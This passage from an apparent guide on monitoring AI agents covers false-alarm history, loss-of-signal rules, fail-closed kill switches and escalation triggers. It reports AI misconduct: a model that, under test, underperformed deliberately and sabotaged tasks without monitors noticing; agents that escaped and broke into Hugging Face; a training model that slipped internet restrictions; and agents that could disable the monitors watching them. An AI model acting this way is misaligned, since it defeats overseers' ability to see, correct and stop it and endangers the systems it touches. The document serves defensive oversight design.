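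On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays falsely showed a mass attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and that the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for it. After the false alarm, NORAD got a separate test site for $16 million.

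The June 1980 false alarms came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June, a faulty chip began changing some of the zeros to twos. At about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's duty officers had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack, so the controller ordered crews to start their engines.

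Three checks kept the alarm from going further:

- The sensors had detected nothing. Satellites look for the heat of a launch and radars track the missile itself, and SAC received some of their data directly, without going through NORAD.
- The numbers on the displays changed in a way that made no sense for a real attack.
- The command posts had different numbers. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records that some displays showed no missiles at all.

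The sensors were the strongest check because they did not depend on the faulty equipment. Ten more displays connected to NORAD's message system would have added almost nothing, since they would all have relied on that equipment. Similarly, monitors that make the same mistakes add little to one another.

Staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also required other actions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. An organisation that raises the escalation level just to get people talking will also trigger the other actions that level requires.

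Three days later, NORAD ran its live system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

NORAD changed the line check to an ordinary test message with no missile count. It also added software to verify outgoing messages and installed a display of those messages, which its staff had previously been unable to see. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

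Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war, and that readying the bombers was prudent. GAO was more concerned, and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive summarises an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that the outcome could have been worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. The independent check was easy to read because the sensors had detected nothing, and it might have been harder to read if there had been more activity that night.

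### Six helicopters and a dust cloud

On 24 April 1980, eight American helicopters took off from the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to rescue hostages in Tehran. They headed for Desert One, a refuelling site nearly 600 nautical miles away in the Iranian desert. The plan stated that the mission needed at least six working helicopters there, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation*.

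Only five of the mission's eight helicopters could continue from Desert One. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) explains how the mission lost the other three.

| Helicopter | Signal | What the crew did | What more information would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 6 | Warning of possible rotor blade failure, about two hours into the flight | Landed, confirmed the warning and abandoned the helicopter | Perhaps the decision: no inspection had found a cracked blade on this model |
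| No. 5 | Failed flight instruments in thick dust, about four hours in | Turned back to the carrier | Probably the decision: clear air was about 25 minutes ahead |
| No. 2 | Partial hydraulic failure | Flew on to Desert One, where nobody could repair it | Probably nothing |

The abort rule worked well. Anyone at Desert One could count the working helicopters, so nobody had to argue, after months of preparation, about whether five might be enough. The commander on the scene reported the number to his superior, who passed it to Washington and said he intended to abort. The Office of the Historian's *After Action Report* records that the president concurred. But the rule could not make the withdrawal safe, and eight men died when a helicopter hit a refuelling aircraft as the force prepared to leave.

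The number the rule depended on was the result of earlier decisions by pilots who had very little information. The blade warning on No. 6, for example, was a proxy for a crack. The hollow part of each blade contained pressurized nitrogen, and a warning meant that the pressure might have dropped, which could be due to a crack, a leaky valve or a bad seal. Maintenance staff had inspected 210 blades from this model, 43 of them because of such warnings, and had found no cracks. Even so, with only 43 cases to go on, as many as 7% of warnings could still have been caused by a crack, and cracks in related models had caused three crashes.

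The US Air Force had a more graded rule for this family of helicopters, allowing up to five hours of flight at 130 knots or less after a blade warning. Helicopter No. 6 was roughly three hours from Desert One, so it could have arrived within that limit, though perhaps not completed the mission. The crew followed their normal procedure. The reviewers objected that the warning had already come up in training, but nobody had researched it and told the crews how reliable it was.

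The dust created a different problem because the plan set no minimum visibility. Its weather annex had a table showing how often dust occurred by place and month, but the pilots said nobody had told them about it. To protect secrecy, the planners had kept the forecasters away from the pilots and passed weather information through an intelligence officer.

Radio silence then kept the crews from filling the gaps in what they knew. The pilots had been told that silence meant all was well and they should continue. Once the dust had separated them, silence could also mean that another helicopter had landed, turned back or lost its radio. The pilot of No. 5 did not know how many other helicopters were still flying, or that the weather at Desert One was clear. The crew of the leading transport plane knew about the weather but did not pass this on. The No. 5 pilot later said he would probably have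 continued if he had known.

The mission could have continued with one more working helicopter, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff report does not claim that it would have succeeded. The helicopters reached Desert One up to 85 minutes late, so the next stage might have run out of darkness. With hindsight, the reviewers recommended a visibility limit fixed in advance, secure messages about the weather and the number of helicopters, and regular short transmissions so that crews could tell whether their radios still worked. They thought these messages probably would not have given the mission away. They also considered it prudent to plan for at least seven helicopters to arrive, since a minimum of six left no margin.

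### Four tests for an indicator

The cases suggest four questions to ask before an indicator goes into a trigger:

- Does it measure the state itself, or a proxy such as a command, a pressure or somebody's report?
- What can its silence mean?
- Could people or programs mistake a drill or a test for the real thing, or the reverse?
- Does an independent source exist, one that the same fault or the same agent could not also mislead?

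Here are the answers for four indicators that the firm might use.

| Indicator | State or proxy? | What silence can mean | Confusion with a test | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console message that an agent has lost write access | Proxy: shows that the command went out | The command failed, or the console stopped | An exercise may show the same message | A trial write that the server refuses |
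| Agent's report that it has made a backup | Proxy: the agent's own account | No backup, or a lost report | A test backup may look like a customer's | Restoring the backup on another machine |
| Server's record of an attempted deletion | Close to the state itself | No attempt, or the server stopped recording | Test servers may send records to the live monitor | The customer's own count of files |
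| Monitor's count of suspicious actions | Proxy: depends on what the monitor recognises | No such actions, a blind spot or a crash | Staged incidents may enter the count | Records from the key service and servers |

Few indicators pass all four tests. An indicator that fails one can still be useful if the firm knows how it fails and limits which decisions are based on it. For instance, an agent's report that a backup is missing is a good reason to investigate, but the firm shouldn't let the agent delete the original just because it reports that the backup succeeded.

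A firm has to stage incidents to test its monitor, and people can mistake these for real ones. Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 began with a drill. Staged records should go through a separate copy of the monitor where possible. If a test has to use the live system, the engineer on duty should have a list of the staged records, kept where the agents can't read it, and should treat any record not on the list as real. The regular message that shows the monitor is working should also have its own format, because a one-digit error could turn "0 incidents" into an alarm.

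An independent source costs money and sometimes slows the response. The firm can still remove write access on a single alert, but it needs an independent source to confirm an indicator before restoring that access.

### When the indicator is a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, often another language model, can read this text for signs of trouble, such as an intention to ignore a restriction. The chain of thought is an attractive indicator because it can reveal a plan before the agent has done anything, whereas a server's records start only when the agent tries to act. Several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

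OpenAI has since reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack quotes Astra's model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well people can follow a model's behaviour from its reasoning.

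These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they do not show that it hides things in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra keeps to its limits more reliably than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

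That last figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the number of flags also halves if a model misbehaves as often as before but its monitor catches only half as much of the misbehaviour. OpenAI's overview does not state how far the flags depended on written reasoning. Its other tests also point to better behaviour, so lost visibility is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

A model's written reasoning does badly on all four tests. It is a proxy, because the text may leave out or misdescribe what led the model to act. If it contains nothing suspicious, that may mean that nothing was wrong or that the model didn't write the problem down. It is also easy to misread when exercises or staged tests are involved. An agent that helps a customer plan a security exercise will write about attacks, which a monitor may mistake for a real plan, and a model may behave differently in a staged test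 than at work. A second monitor that reads the same text isn't independent, because it misses whatever the text leaves out, so the firm has to look at what the agent did.

The firm can still use written reasoning, but it should trust alarming text much more than reassuring text. In the earlier example, one monitor raised 2,088 alerts over 100,000 days, and only 90 were real. Suppose those alerts come from server records, and a second monitor then reads the agents' reasoning and finds nothing. The second monitor has the same 2% false-alarm rate as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's.

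| Share of incidents that the reasoning monitor catches | Real incidents among the alerts it does not confirm | Probability that such an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 of 1,967 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 63 of 2,021 | 3.1% |

In the first case, the probability is below the 0.8% at which the firm can lift its restrictions, but in the second it is still above the 2% at which the firm would impose them. The reasoning monitor would have to catch at least 83% of incidents for a lack of alerts to justify returning to normal, and a detection rate that high is hard to prove. The firm should therefore be willing to raise the level because of written reasoning, but never lower it without other evidence.

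An agent's written reasoning may also be least reliable as an indicator for some of the actions that matter most to the firm. OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A complicated theft may take a lot of visible planning, but deleting a backup can take a single command. Holding requests for one-step actions like this on the server until a person confirms them protects the firm better than having a monitor read the agent's explanation.

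Later models may be even harder to monitor. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through some of the same internal layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about the design's effect on Astra than about other companies copying and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

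The firm cannot wait for such a standard, because its supplier may replace the model behind its agents at any time. The dashboard would look the same after the change, even if the monitor caught far fewer incidents. Before the new model gets write access, engineers should repeat the staged tests to measure the detection rate again. Until they finish, the status page should mark the data as partial, even if every log is arriving on time.

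## Rules for missing, late and contradictory information

The triggers in the firm's table cannot fire when no data arrives, so the firm also needs a loss-of-signal trigger, which treats the absence of an expected signal for a stated time as grounds for changing level. The firm can respond to lost data in four ways.

| Response | When it is right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last level | The gap is too short for serious harm to develop, or another source still covers the same agents | The gap can drag on without anyone deciding that it should |
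| Raise the level | Trouble often causes the silence, or the higher level costs little | If outages are frequent, people stop taking the level seriously |
| Go to a safe state | Serious harm could come before anyone restores the signal, and stopping does little damage | A small fault in the monitor halts useful work |
| Declare the status unknown | People or programs outside the firm rely on the label | It protects nobody unless duties come with it |

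The firm can combine these. "Unknown" works best as the data mark beside the level, because a separate level called "unknown" would leave customers unsure whether agents can still change their systems. The label "Restricted, data none" shows both the level and the state of the data.

Keeping the last level is easier to defend when a backup source takes over. NEI (2024) added such a backup to its guidance for nuclear plants. When a plant's seismic instruments are out of service, its staff can still declare an Unusual Event for an earthquake, provided people in the control room felt shaking and the shift manager or emergency director confirmed the earthquake in some suitable way.

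### What a silent monitor implies

A monitor's silence suggests an incident only if incidents make silence more likely. Suppose the firm's monitor goes silent on 1% of days without an incident, because of routine faults such as a full disk or a failed update. Incidents occur on 0.1% of days, as before. The table shows how many days out of 100,000 are silent.

| Share of incidents that silence the monitor | Silent days with an incident | Silent days without one | Probability of an incident, given silence |
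|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 999 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 20 | 999 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |

If the monitor goes silent no more often during incidents than on ordinary days, its silence leaves the probability of an incident at 0.1%. If half of all incidents silence it, its silence raises the probability to 4.8%. That is above the 2% threshold the firm got from the cost-loss rule, so silence alone justifies moving to Restricted. The probability reaches that threshold when about 20% of incidents silence the monitor.

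Even if the monitor went silent by coincidence, the firm has less reason to believe that nothing is wrong. When the monitor is working and raises no alert, the probability of an incident is about 0.01%, because the monitor would have caught most incidents. Without the monitor, the probability returns to 0.1%. This is still far below 2%, so it justifies Watch, with engineers reading the customers' server records directly.

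The firm has had too few incidents to measure how often incidents silence the monitor, but its engineers can look at how the monitor could fail. If it runs on the same machine as the agents, an agent that fills the disk can do damage and stop the monitor at the same time. If the agents can reach the logging service, one of them could switch it off. Either weakness makes it plausible that more than 20% of incidents silence the monitor. The engineers can also check how many agents went quiet at once. When all 400 go quiet in the same second, the most likely cause is a fault in something they share. It is more suspicious when one agent goes quiet while its server keeps running.

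Shared faults can do a lot of damage without an attacker. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes one such case from December 2024, when OpenAI introduced a service to collect more data about its own computer clusters. Within four minutes, the service had overwhelmed the software that manages the clusters. ChatGPT and other products were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours.

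Waiting a short time helps separate innocent outages from those that occur during incidents. Suppose nine in ten outages on ordinary days end within 15 minutes because the monitor restarts itself, while outages during incidents last longer. After 15 minutes, only about 100 of the 999 innocent outages remain. If just 10% of incidents silence the monitor, the probability of an incident is then 10 in 110, or 9%, and the break-even falls from 20% to about 2%.

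The firm could therefore move to Watch as soon as the monitor misses a signal, and to Restricted after 15 minutes. This would give an agent or intruder who causes the outage up to 15 minutes with write access and less supervision, so the servers' hold on requests to delete backups should work even when the monitor does not.

### Loss-of-signal rules in plants, drones and spacecraft

Under the 2012 guidance for nuclear plants, an unplanned loss of control-room indications for 15 minutes or longer was an Unusual Event. NEI deleted that rule in 2024, arguing that plants have the staff and procedures to deal with such a loss without activating an emergency plan. It kept the more serious class, an Alert, for a loss that coincides with a reactor trip (a rapid shutdown) or the start of emergency core cooling, when missing indications matter much more.

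The same revision is stricter about a reactor in cold shutdown. A long loss of the water-level reading leads to an Alert, as does a significant drop in the water level. These rules bring in people but don't change the state of the reactor. Operators and automatic systems are responsible for the safe state, in which the reactor is shut down and cooling water keeps flowing.

The firm could base its response to a monitor failure on what else is happening at the time. If the monitor fails during a quiet period, moving to Watch is enough for the first 15 minutes. If it fails while an alert is open, or while an agent is converting a live database, the firm should restrict the agents involved at once.

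A drone has much less time. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, by default treats the pilot's radio as lost after half a second without a signal. The drone then holds its position for five seconds in case the signal returns and, if it doesn't, flies home and lands. Flying home requires a position fix, so a drone that has also lost satellite navigation has to come down where it is. Large drones in American airspace that lose their link follow a route the operator programmed in advance, and can transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers, who can then clear other aircraft out of the way.

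Spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the onboard computer tries the spare receiver, because the main one may have failed. Many spacecraft also enter a safe mode, in which they turn their solar panels towards the Sun, point an antenna at Earth, switch off nonessential equipment and wait.

In April 1978, controllers busy with a fault on Voyager 1 forgot to send Voyager 2 a command for a week. Voyager 2's timer ran out, and the spacecraft switched to its spare receiver. This was a false alarm, because the main receiver still worked, and the spare turned out to have a fault that made it hard to reach. The spacecraft later switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. Controllers had to wait about another week for the timer to run out again and bring back the spare, which they then learned to use. The timer's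 second switch rescued the mission, but the spare's fault shows why people should test a fallback before they need it.

| System | Lost signal | Time allowed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant under the 2012 guidance | Control-room indications | 15 minutes | Staff declare an Unusual Event |
| Drone with PX4's default settings | The pilot's radio | 0.5 seconds, then 5 seconds of holding position | It flies home and lands |
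| Voyager 2 in 1978 | Commands from Earth | 7 days | It switches receivers |

The timers differ so widely because harm happens faster in some deployments than in others. A drone can hit something within seconds, whereas a spacecraft between planets can usually wait.

### Government advice on failed monitors

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that recommend shutdown policies for failed monitors. The summaries by The Vanguard USA and the National Law Review mention no time limit, so an operator has to choose its own.

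The practices also include steps to prevent an incident from disabling a monitor. According to the National Law Review, operators should keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs. They should also treat everything a monitor reads as a possible attack, since an agent's output could contain text that exploits a weakness in the monitor. Another suggestion is to plant canaries, which are decoys that no agent has a reason to touch. The firm's canary could be a fake access key that alerts the engineer directly when anyone uses it, so it would still work while the log monitor is down.

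If something goes wrong, the recommended practices are to shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Before restarting, operators should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms all work.

### How fast OpenAI can stop its agents

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the safeguards the company has strengthened since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the post also covers Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

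Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains how it works:

1. A job, such as a training run, gets an identifier from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends this identifier each time it asks for output from a model.
3. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a person has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request, whichever model the job is using.

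The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the traffic. OpenAI placed the check in the few central systems through which all experiments get their output, because researchers constantly change the experiments' code.

After this kind of stop, the underlying process may keep running without access to the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If one of the firm's agents has already started a script that deletes files, the script will continue unless the customer's server cancels it.

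Control Room also fails closed: if the service goes down for any reason, every request for output is refused until it returns (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). On 9 November this rule already applied to all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. If a monitor goes silent, however, Control Room keeps approving requests until it receives an order to stop. Neither Diario TI nor Raj describes an automatic stop for that case.

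On 20 September, a model in training used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. The incident showed that ordering a stop can take much longer than carrying it out.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From the breach to the monitor's alert | Within 15 minutes |
| From the alert to the start of a person's review | 3 minutes |
| From the alert to the end of the run | About 2.5 hours |
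| From a stop order to the end of model output, with Control Room | At most 35 seconds |

The run should have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone finally ended it by hand. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

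OpenAI already had a rule for such confusion. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The rule covered training with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably included this run. If so, the run continued for about two hours too long. The rule is good for ambiguous evidence because doubt leads to a pause, but in September it depended on people who were unsure what was supposed to happen.

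Nine days after the incident, OpenAI proposed that a priority alert call the person on duty and automatically pause the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key*. The firm's loss-of-signal trigger should do the same. A program can remove write access when the 15 minutes are up, and the engineer can decide whether to restore it.

These figures all come from OpenAI. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has validated how Control Room works. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system to end jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. An outside tester could switch off Control Room without warning and check whether every job loses its output.

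The September timings deserve somewhat more trust, because they describe a real event and include an embarrassing failure. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring, the security team received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The replay is weaker evidence because people who have studied an incident can build a monitor that would have caught it, and the next incident may look different.

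### When stopping does the damage

Failing closed suits OpenAI's research because the company mostly loses time and money when an experiment is halted. Control Room does not cover the systems that serve OpenAI's customers.

The same rule would cost the firm more than it saved. Its monitor stops reporting on about ten days in every 1,000. Stopping all the agents on those days would cost $5 million, using the earlier figure of $500,000 each time, while the one incident the firm can expect in those 1,000 days would cost $2 million. Restricting the agents on the ten days instead would cost $200,000.

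Poor information also makes people stop more than they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. An up-to-date list of which agents share a model, a server and a type of job would let the firm restrict 30 agents instead of 400.

The timing of a stop can matter more than its length. If the monitor stops reporting while an agent is halfway through converting a shop's order database, cutting the agent off could ruin the data, but letting it continue leaves it with write access and no monitoring. Any better option has to be set up before the monitor fails.

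A better design would let the conversion stop at any point. The agent converts the orders in a copy of the database while the shop keeps using the original. It works in batches, and the database applies each batch completely or not at all. When the copy is ready, a person approves the switch to it. If the monitor fails before the switch, the server abandons the copy and the shop continues with the original. After the switch, going back to the original would lose any orders placed since, so the safe state is to keep using the converted database and remove the agent's access.

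The safe state therefore depends on the task, and sometimes on how far along it is. The firm could start with a list like this.

| Task | Danger of a sudden halt | Safe state | What brings it about | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and proposing repairs | None | The agent halts | The service that runs the model | At once |
| Editing a customer's code | Half an edit goes live | The last approved version stays in use | The code store | 1 minute |
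| Converting a database, before the switch | Mixed formats | The original stays in use | The database server | 5 minutes |
| Converting a database, after the switch | Lost orders, if anyone goes back | The converted database stays in use, without the agent | The database server | 1 minute |
| Replacing access keys | Programs lose access to services they need | Old keys keep working until each program has its new one | The key service | 5 minutes |
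| Closing a security hole that attackers know about | The hole stays open | The firewall blocks outside access to the affected service | The firewall | 5 minutes |

None of these safe states relies on the agent to clean up, because the agent may be causing the problem. The time limits are first guesses, and engineers should test them by interrupting practice jobs at random moments.

The safe state may have to last a long time. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Leaving old access keys in use is fine for an afternoon but risky for a month, so the plan also has to name a person who will complete the remaining work.

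The engineer can add the safe state to the work order. If nobody can describe a safe state for a job, the agent should not have write access for it.

### When two monitors disagree

It is easier to decide fairly which source takes precedence before the sources conflict. NEI does this for radiation readings. Plants calculate their trigger readings in advance, using an assumed release and assumed weather. If staff have a dose estimate based on actual conditions, NEI says they should use it instead.

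At the firm, the log monitor might raise an alert while the server monitor does not. If the server monitor is working and its mistakes are independent, the probability of an incident falls from 4.3% to about 0.5%, which is low enough to lift the restriction. If the server monitor has crashed, the probability stays at 4.3%. The rule has to keep these two cases apart:

1. Move to Restricted on the first alert, before comparing the monitors.
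2. Check when each monitor last received data. Treat one with out-of-date data as missing, even if its last reading was reassuring.
3. Send both monitors a staged record of the same kind of action, to find out whether each can still detect it.
4. Give more weight to records that the agents cannot edit than to the agents' own logs and summaries.
5. If nobody has shown within 30 minutes that the alert is false, keep the restriction and mark the data as partial for every agent that either monitor covers.

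Under the government practices, people should also verify key facts, and models from outside the agent's family should cross-check them. Cross-checking with other models helps less than it seems to, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### How old each kind of data may be

The second step of that rule requires a maximum age for each kind of data. The engineer can calculate it by subtracting the firm's response time from the time in which serious harm could develop. If an agent could seriously damage a customer's files in ten minutes, and removing its write access takes five, the records may be at most five minutes old. If the result is zero or less, no monitor is quick enough, and the server has to hold the action until a person approves it.

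OpenAI faces the same problem with long tasks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI's AI reviewer checks agents in advanced training runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn could leave a long gap between checks, so the company is moving towards running them at least every 30 minutes.

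Some data always arrive too late to use in a trigger. NEI deleted an action level that relied on samples of released liquid, partly because collecting and analysing them could take several hours, while plant staff have 15 minutes to assess an emergency.

| Data | Maximum age | What to do when it is older |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that the monitor is working | 1 minute | Move to Watch; move to Restricted after 15 minutes |
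| Agents' logs and the servers' own records | 5 minutes | Mark the data as partial; restrict the agents concerned after 15 minutes |
| Test that a removed login no longer works | 1 hour | Repeat the test |
| Trial restoration of a customer's backup | 1 day before a conversion, otherwise 30 days | Do not start work that could destroy the original |
| Staged test of the monitor's detection rate | 90 days, or until the model changes | Mark the data as partial and repeat the test |

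A record's age should run from the time of the event, as recorded by a clock the agents cannot change. Otherwise, logs from 13:00 that arrive at 15:00 would make the dashboard look up to date.

These limits apply only to reassuring data. A customer's report of deleted records may come two days late, but the agent may still be deleting others. The firm should act as soon as the report arrives and keep it open until someone has investigated it.

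## When an AI agent should continue, ask or stop

An agent can also apply rules itself, before anything reaches a monitor. The firm can set these rules in advance to determine whether the agent should continue, ask a person or stop at each step. The rules can depend on what the agent is about to do or on how sure it is that it is right.

### What the agent is doing and how sure it is

An action-based trigger fires when the agent is about to take a certain kind of action, such as deleting something nobody can restore or opening a system outside its work order. An uncertainty-based trigger fires when the agent, or a program that scores its work, estimates that the agent is likely to be wrong.

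Suppose an agent has to clear a test database but has connected to the live one by mistake, and is 99% sure it has the right one. A rule to ask whenever its confidence falls below 90% would not make it ask, because the mistaken belief that leads it to delete the data also makes it confident. A rule to ask before clearing any database would make it ask, because that rule doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

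Action-based triggers produce more questions than uncertainty-based ones. Suppose the firm's agents take 1,000 irreversible actions a month and ten are mistakes. The agents are unsure about 50 of the 1,000, including two of the mistakes. If they ask only when unsure, reviewers get 50 questions and can catch at most two mistakes. If they ask before every irreversible action, reviewers get 1,000 questions and can catch all ten. The firm's agents already ask 200 questions an hour, so another 1,000 a month would add little to the reviewers' workload.

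Asking before every reversible action would be impractical, so the firm needs uncertainty-based triggers for those actions. These triggers can also catch mistakes that break no rule, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program it has permission to edit. The firm could combine them with rule-based triggers.

| | Reversible and in the work order | Irreversible or outside the work order |
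|---|---|---|
| The agent is confident | Continue | Ask, and wait for the answer |
| The agent is unsure | Look for the answer or ask, and do other work meanwhile | Ask, and wait for the answer |
| Nobody answers in time | Take the option that is easiest to undo, and record it | Do not act; go to the safe state |

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents check a set of written rules before every consequential action, then proceed, correct themselves or escalate to a person. They argue that this works better than a filter outside the agent, but acknowledge that a language model can reach different conclusions about the same action on different runs, and that planted instructions can mislead it. The agent's check is therefore useful for catching problems early, but the customer's server should still hold irreversible actions.

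### How well models know when they are failing

An agent's stated confidence is an unreliable trigger for escalation, because an agent that claims to be 90% sure may be right less often than nine times out of ten. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey by Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), cites a substantial body of work that finds language models overconfident. It also describes how errors compound in long tasks when an agent saves a weak early result and treats it as fact in later steps. Each of those later steps can look sound to the agent.

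Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *LEASH*. Their system lets a small, cheap model work on a computer task and hands the task to a stronger model when the small one seems likely to fail. They compared several ways to predict failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0.5 is guessing. For two small models, the best measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own output scored only 0.49 and 0.54 at predicting failure during a task. They didn't test confidence that a model states in words, citing earlier findings that it can be unreliable in long tasks.

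LEASH checks whether the small model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it works, are closer to those from its past failures or its past successes. During a task, this method scored 0.61 and 0.58, which is better than guessing but still weak. An agent's uncertainty can help the firm decide which work to look at first, but the firm can't rely on it to catch a particular mistake.

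### Setting the threshold from a chosen workload

A signal this weak can still be useful if the threshold suits the number of cases that somebody can handle. LEASH starts from the share of tasks to hand over and works back to the thresholds:

1. The small model attempts a set of reference tasks, and the system records its hidden states and whether it succeeded.
2. The operator chooses a share to hand over, say 40% of all tasks, with 20% going over before work starts. The check during the work must then hand over 25% of the remaining 80%.
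3. The first threshold is the score that 20% of the reference tasks exceed at the start.
4. The second is the score that 25% of the remaining tasks exceed at their worst step.

When a task is judged by its worst step, one high score is enough to hand it over. Even if only 1% of steps exceeded the threshold, and steps were independent, about 40% of fifty-step tasks would be handed over.

Wang and colleagues tested LEASH on OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out through ordinary computer screens. Claude Opus 5 was the stronger model. These are the results with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the four small models.

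| Method | Tasks handed over | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0% | 37.4% | Not given |
| Handing over tasks at random | 64.4% | 61.7% | $0.38 |
| LEASH | 64.1% | 73.7% | $0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 for everything | 100% | 72.9% | $0.51 |

Across the four small models, LEASH did 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points better than random handover at about the same rate. Nearly half of its advantage in the table comes from another feature. After a handover, the small model keeps monitoring, and if its score is high, the stronger model has to reconsider its next action. Without that feature, success falls to 67.9%.

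The firm could set its own thresholds this way, starting from the number of questions its reviewers can answer. But the chosen rate controls only the workload, and the risk can still change. If a faulty update makes every job harder, reviewers will get more questions than they planned for under a fixed threshold. If the firm raises the threshold to keep the number steady, agents will carry on with work they would have asked about the day before. OSWorld also counts failed tasks without measuring how much harm a failure would do.

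### Why a busy agent should sometimes ask sooner

Often the agent knows exactly what information it is missing, such as whether a shop has to keep orders from before 2020. It could search the shop's records, ask someone, or continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of other work. Any question it has asked stays in the queue meanwhile, and the agent can withdraw it if a search succeeds. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The best policy minimizes the average total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

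Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer at all. If p is the initial probability that they do, α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, and k searches have failed, the next search succeeds with probability:

q = p × α × (1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

With p at 60% and α at 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and 4% after four. An agent with no other work should search until it reaches a set number of failures, then ask. That number depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. In one example, where the penalty for a period of delay is 1, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for an interruption is 1.5 or less, but only after three failures if it is 8.

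Having other work changes the best choice. Suppose that a period of delay, an interruption and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The person is available half the time. The records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and one search will show whether they do. The model then gives these average total penalties.

| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
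|---|---|---|
| No other work left | **3.10** | 3.30 |
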